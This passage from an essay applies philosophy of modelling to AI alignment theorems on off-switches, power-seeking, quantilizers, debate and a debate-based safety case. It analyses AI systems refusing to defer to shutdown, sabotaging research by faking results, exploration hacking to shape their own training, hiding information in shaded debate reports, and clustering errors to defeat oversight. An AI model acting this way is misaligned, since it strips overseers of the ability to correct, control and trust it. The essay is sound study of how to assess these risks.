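A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, which leaves fewer predators and, surprisingly, more prey. With invented values of 1 for *r*, 0.5 for *m*, 0.1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, there are 10 of each. If the pesticide changes *r* to 0.8 and *m* to 0.7, there are 8 predators and 14 prey. Suppose the land can support at most 100 prey, and their growth slows as they approach that limit. The pesticide still reduces the predators, from 9 to about 7, and increases the prey, from 10 to 14. The simple model also implies that both populations rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but adding the limit removes those cycles.

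Weisberg calls the surviving result a robust theorem. Other things being equal, if a system has the structure that the models share, the result follows. To apply the theorem, a researcher still has to show that the real system has that structure and that no other cause overrides its effect.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models proves little. If we know that one of the models is true, a result they all share must be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true, and the agreement may then reflect something the models have in common rather than anything in the world. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, reply that a false model can have true parts. They distinguish three kinds of assumption:

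- Substantial assumptions describe the causes that the model is about.
- Galilean assumptions remove the influence of other causes.
- Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable.

If a result survives when modellers swap one set of tractability assumptions for another, it probably comes from the substantial assumptions, which they already had some reason to believe. This seems a good reply, but the result is still only as credible as those substantial assumptions.

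The off-switch game's tractability assumptions hardly matter. Its proof works for any probability distribution over the value of the action, so Russell's choice of an even spread in the hotel example makes no difference. The result fails without the substantial assumption that the human's answer reveals whether the action is good. Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that such a failure can reveal a cause that matters in the real system. Neth assumed a fixed rate of wrong answers, while Agrawal and colleagues assumed a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. In both models, the robot defers if it is uncertain enough relative to the human's unreliability, and stops deferring once it is too confident. This is a robust theorem in Weisberg's sense, though a more modest one than "uncertain robots defer". Private information and other robots can override this effect.

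The original debate theorem failed when theorists dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. They have repeatedly repaired it by writing new rules and adding conditions, so the later theorems are about different procedures and don't show that the original result was robust. But some of the conditions are closely related. Li and colleagues show that the stability required by the 2025 rules is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity theorists already used to work out how many questions a checker must ask about an untrusted proof. A judge can manage with a single AI system if the answer survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, and this condition implies a limit of the same kind.

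Different procedures need very similar conditions, which is encouraging. But Orzack and Sober's objection applies here, because the procedures all treat human judgement as a black box.

### What a proof adds

*The vanity of rigour in economics* (Cartwright, 2009) defends economists' unrealistic assumptions when they help isolate a cause. Galileo rolled balls down smooth planes to learn what gravity does when little else interferes, and a modeller can leave things out for the same reason. Cartwright worries about assumptions that don't isolate a cause. Economic theory has few general principles, so modellers must specify a model economy in great detail before they can deduce anything from it. If the conclusion depends on those details, it describes what the cause does in that economy, and a more rigorous deduction doesn't make it any truer of other economies. Kuorikoski and colleagues report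 Cartwright's further complaint that modellers rarely vary these assumptions, even though they most need varying.

The power-seeking theorems assume that one region of options includes an exact copy of another. The proof needs this assumption only to match up the states whose rewards it swaps, not to remove an interfering cause. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on much less. It follows from the cap on each action's probability, whatever the actions are, as long as the hidden harm is never negative.

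Making a proof more certain usually adds little to an argument about real systems. Suppose we are 99% sure that a proof is correct and 30% sure that its transfer assumptions are true. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 29.7%, and having a computer check the proof raises it to at most 30%. But trying to prove a result rigorously can also reveal its transfer assumptions. Theorists discovered that debate needed stable arguments when they tried to prove that it worked for debaters with limited computing power.

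### Chameleon models

Readers can lose sight of a theorem's assumptions as other people cite it. Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar at Stanford, calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions are dubious but people apply its conclusions uncritically to the real economy. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes his account of how this happens. An author called Q builds a model, perhaps only to explore what some assumptions imply. Others write "Q shows that X" as shorthand for "X follows from Q's assumptions", and some readers start to treat X as a plausible claim about the world. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, supporters reply that every model has unrealistic assumptions, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it. People can therefore use the model as guidance until someone challenges it, then defend it as only an illustration.

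A result can lose its conditions without anyone being dishonest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated the main conditions of their off-switch theorem, but the phrase "provably beneficial" leaves them out. One way to detect this problem is to restore the conditions and check whether the claim still supports the decision. The best-known power-seeking result, with its conditions, is that in finite Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep more options open. Few people would change AI policy because of that statement alone.

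Pfleiderer wants economists to check a model's assumptions against what they know of the world before they test it or use it in policy. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, argue that economists should instead test such models rigorously. This is good advice for best-of-n sampling and debate, which researchers can test on existing systems. It is less useful for claims about machines far more capable than today's. Researchers might get decisive evidence about those claims only once the danger is present, so checking the assumptions may be the only test they can do in time.

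### Small errors in a model's structure

Even a nearly correct model can make very bad predictions. In 2014 the philosopher Roman Frigg and colleagues described how this can happen when the equation is slightly wrong, even if the starting point is exactly right. This differs from the butterfly effect, in which a small error about the starting point grows.

In an invented example, *x* is the number of fish in a pond as a fraction of the most it can hold. Rule A makes next year's fraction 4*x*(1 − *x*). Rule B multiplies that by (1 − 0.01*x*), so for the same *x* the two rules never differ by more than 1%. Starting from 0.3, they give:

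| Year | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Forecasters often run a model from many starting points to estimate probabilities. Frigg and colleagues argue that this may not help, because every run uses the same wrong rule.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that such examples don't show that small structural errors are usually so damaging. The damage depends on the model and the question. A model that is useless for predicting the eighth year might still be good enough for estimating a long-run average.

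Some alignment theorems depend on a close comparison between two options. In the version of the hotel example where Rob is confident, he stops asking Alice once 1.2% of her answers are misleading. Just above that rate, asking is still worth almost as much as booking outright by Rob's estimates, so a small error in the model hardly changes the value of asking but can reverse his choice. The choice matters to people who want a working off-switch, because Rob's estimates may be wrong. The quantilizer's bound is less fragile. If the base distribution causes disasters twice as often as its designers thought, the limit on the quantilizer's risk only doubles.

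### Comparing mechanisms

Toxicologists test chemicals on animals to learn what they would do to people. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), describes a circularity here. Researchers seem to need to know how a chemical affects people before they can tell whether rats are a good guide, but then they would not need the rats. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the mechanism where the species are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. By comparing how rats, mice and people process it, researchers could argue that people resemble rats more than mice in the respects that matter. Late stages are especially informative, because an earlier difference matters only if it affects what happens later.

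Debate has stages that researchers can compare in this way. The critic has to find a real error, point it out, and get the judge to recognize it. Elasky and colleagues looked at whether the critic was better than the judge and whether the judge checked the objections, so they could suggest why debate helped some pairs of models and not others. A developer with a new judge could test the last stage alone by giving the judge a mix of real and spurious objections. This test would not reveal obfuscated arguments, where debate fails at the first stage because the critic can't find the error.

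Steel's method is harder to apply to the shutdown theorems. Their mechanism is a comparison of expected utilities, and nobody can yet identify a stage at which a large language model makes such a comparison. Researchers can compare only the final behaviour, which several mechanisms might produce.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth ends the paper on off-switches with a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI systems will be beneficial. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs, but real systems may not satisfy them. For example, a robot will defer if it maximizes expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs correctly and has perfect access to what people want. Weak assumptions cover many more systems but let us prove much less. Once a robot thinks that people might give misleading answers, nothing guarantees that it will defer. Neth accepts that some assumptions might be "just right",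 but thinks we know too little about future AI to be confident of finding them.

Best-of-n sampling and Nayebi's proposal each avoid an assumption about the agent's goals or the human, but rely more heavily on other information. The cap on harm from best-of-n sampling holds for any network, whatever its goals, but developers still need to know how often the base model does harm. Nayebi's agent defers to the human however often the human makes mistakes, but its designers have to supply accurate scores for five objectives.

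That can be a good trade if the new assumption is easier to check. Developers can sample a base model's outputs millions of times, but they can't inspect the prior of a machine that doesn't exist. They will still have trouble measuring harms too rare to appear in the sample.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, proposes a different way of choosing assumptions. It starts from the high standards that already apply to critical infrastructure and argues that developers of AI systems above some level of risk should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their systems' safety. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets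 the specification in the world model.

Such a proof needn't assume that the system maximizes utility or updates its beliefs correctly. The strong assumptions are in the world model instead, where other people can read and criticize them. Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models detailed enough for the threats that worry people most, such as what a new molecule would do to the human body. Carey's objection to the off-switch game is similar, because a robot certain of a faulty formula and a verifier with a faulty world model both reason correctly from a false premise.

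Defenders can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. Engineers design bridges for the heaviest load they expect, without predicting the weight of each vehicle. A separate monitor can compare the model with what happens and switch control to a simple backup when the two diverge.

How convincing this is depends on what the system can affect. Suppose an AI system only opens and closes the valves of a water tank. Engineers understand tanks well enough to prove that this one will never overflow as long as the inflow stays below some maximum. If the same system also writes messages to the staff, it might persuade someone to open a valve by hand, so the world model would have to describe how people respond to messages. The approach therefore seems able to escape Neth's dilemma for narrow systems with few ways to act, but for a general assistant it needs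 a model of human behaviour that nobody has.

### Problems a model has no room for

A model can't show how a proposal handles a problem that can't arise in the model. In a typical gridworld, a door can be open or closed, but an agent can't break it up for parts. The designers' wishes are easy to state because they concern the squares and objects that make up the grid. Most arrangements of the grid are also about as good as the original, whereas most large changes to the real world would be for the worse, because people have spent a long time arranging it to suit themselves.

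Good behaviour in such a grid is therefore no evidence that an agent would leave useful things intact, understand vague wishes or avoid large changes. The five grids used to test attainable utility preservation had the same limitation, since their agents could not build a helper.

Models of some dangers may need a minimum complexity to be informative. A researcher might prove that a new training method works in a simple setting, then find that ordinary training on human feedback works there too, because the setting lacks the problem the new method was supposed to solve. Adding the problem may make the setting too complicated for a proof.

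The example of the coin and the arm is a reason not to be too pessimistic, because it contains the whole problem of managing the news in a few lines of arithmetic. Armstrong's world with the second robot is also a small grid. Small models can contain a problem that somebody has already identified, and modellers can often study such problems one at a time. Small models are less promising when the danger comes from several problems acting together, or from a strategy that nobody expected. One partial remedy for unexpected strategies is to have one person design the environment and another, who doesn't fully know how it works, design the agent.

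### Whether negative results transfer better

Leike and colleagues regarded failure in a simple grid as more informative than success. One reason to agree is that a claim like "this penalty prevents side effects" covers every case, so a single failure refutes it, while a success confirms only one case. But the failure counts only if the claim was supposed to cover cases like that one. A defender of attainable utility preservation could respond to Armstrong's counterexample by limiting the claim to agents that can't build helpers. The counterexample would then show that applying the result to a real system requires assuming the system can't build helpers, but not that the penalty fails on any particular system.

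Negative results can also be artefacts of the model, and the limit that Li and colleagues proved for debate may be one. In their example with three levels of published papers, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so he may need about 190 debates to be 95% sure of catching one. Their theorem implies that no other rules can greatly reduce the number of human judgements needed to find a flaw if the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. But people's judgements are related, and someone who rejects one statistical shortcut will probably reject a similar one. The limit does not cover work by Chen and others, which Li and colleagues mention, because that work assumes an algebraic structure in the answers.

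An alarming result can still be a positive claim in the logical sense. The power-seeking theorems, for example, describe what most reward functions favour, so applying them to a real system requires as many assumptions as applying a reassuring theorem would.

The better argument for giving priority to negative results is that wrongly trusting a positive one can do more harm. If a success is an artefact of the toy model, developers who trust it may deploy a dangerous system, whereas trusting a failure that is an artefact may lead them to waste time on it or abandon a method that would have worked. Developers therefore have good reason to act on a negative result before they are sure that it transfers, even if it is no more likely to transfer than a positive one.

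### A safety case built on debate

In a safety case, developers present their evidence that a system is safe for a particular use and explain step by step why that evidence is enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a case would need to contain for a system trained by debate. The paper was written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its co-authors include Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018.

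The imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages research, for example by faking results.

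The argument has four steps. Training has taught the system to play the debate game almost as well as possible. A system that plays that well is mostly honest, which here means that it gives correct answers. It stays honest in use because the developers keep training it through debate. Its remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster. These steps rest on further premises:

| Premise | Evidence it would need | State of the evidence in 2025 |
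|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play almost optimally | A proof | Expected from prover-estimator debate |
| Training has reached such play, and not something worse | Theory about realistic training, and a guarantee that the system did not hold back | Weak theory, and no known way to get the guarantee |
| A debate gives the same answer as examining every argument | A proof that obfuscated arguments lose | Expected from prover-estimator debate |
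| Examining every argument would give true answers | Theory and attempts to find exceptions | Several open objections |
| Small errors don't change the answer | Not known | Blank |
| Human judges, and the AI systems that imitate them, make few systematic errors | Trial debates, known answers, tests of whether the imitators can deceive | Likely to be among the hardest parts |
| The error rate stays low in use | Proof that continued training is set up correctly | Straightforward |
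| The remaining errors can't add up to sabotage | Analysis of possible attacks, and isolation between runs | Plausible for this use |

The theorems about debate directly support only two of these premises, the ones that call for a proof about the game. The blank entry concerns stability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice can meet the stability condition for a piece of software by providing enough tests to show that the code is probably correct, even if each test alone is weak evidence. Nobody knows how many questions in AI research have arguments like that.

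The missing guarantee about training is more worrying. A system might deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't help if the system avoids that strategy. Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks, such as training one debater further while keeping the other fixed and seeing whether the fixed one's reward drops. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

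The premise about human judges has more evidence than it had in 2025, but the evidence is mixed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most positive findings about debate still come from experiments in which the judge can't see the reference material. Elasky and colleagues avoided that problem and consider their results relevant to such a safety case, but they add that the case also needs assumptions about whether training converges, whether the system explores enough, and whether it can win with obfuscated arguments.

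The last premise in the table needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, that one action in 1,000 is bad, and that sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But a system that takes ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others has the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that the system chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible, so the developers would also have to show that it can't concentrate them in one run. Resetting the data centre doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a run.

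Correct answers may not be enough either. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper could be true but subtly misleading. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a related problem in the 2023 rules for judgements that vary from person to person. At each step, a debater must report a probability, and the judge rejects it only if it differs from an estimate of the true figure by a set amount (1/600 in the simplest case). A debater can shade its reports by less than that and still win. The shading can carry information about a question nobody asked, which might influence what the judge believes about that question. The amount of information grows with the square of the shading and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the judge also check for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This limits the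 strategy but takes more work for the judge.

Li and colleagues published new rules in 2026 that strengthen part of the argument. They expect training to settle on honest play more reliably under these rules than under the 2025 ones. But the new rules don't address exploration hacking or biased judges.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally, because researchers have mostly presented them as justifications for deploying a system that is already built. In industries such as aviation, engineers are supposed to use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which does argue for a deployment. Its authors wrote it before anyone had built the system, and used its gaps to plan the institute's alignment research.

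Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a strong argument from the sketch with current techniques. Even if researchers filled every gap in the table, the argument would apply only where a few errors do little damage. Developers could not rely on retraining the system after its mistakes if one bad action could be catastrophic.
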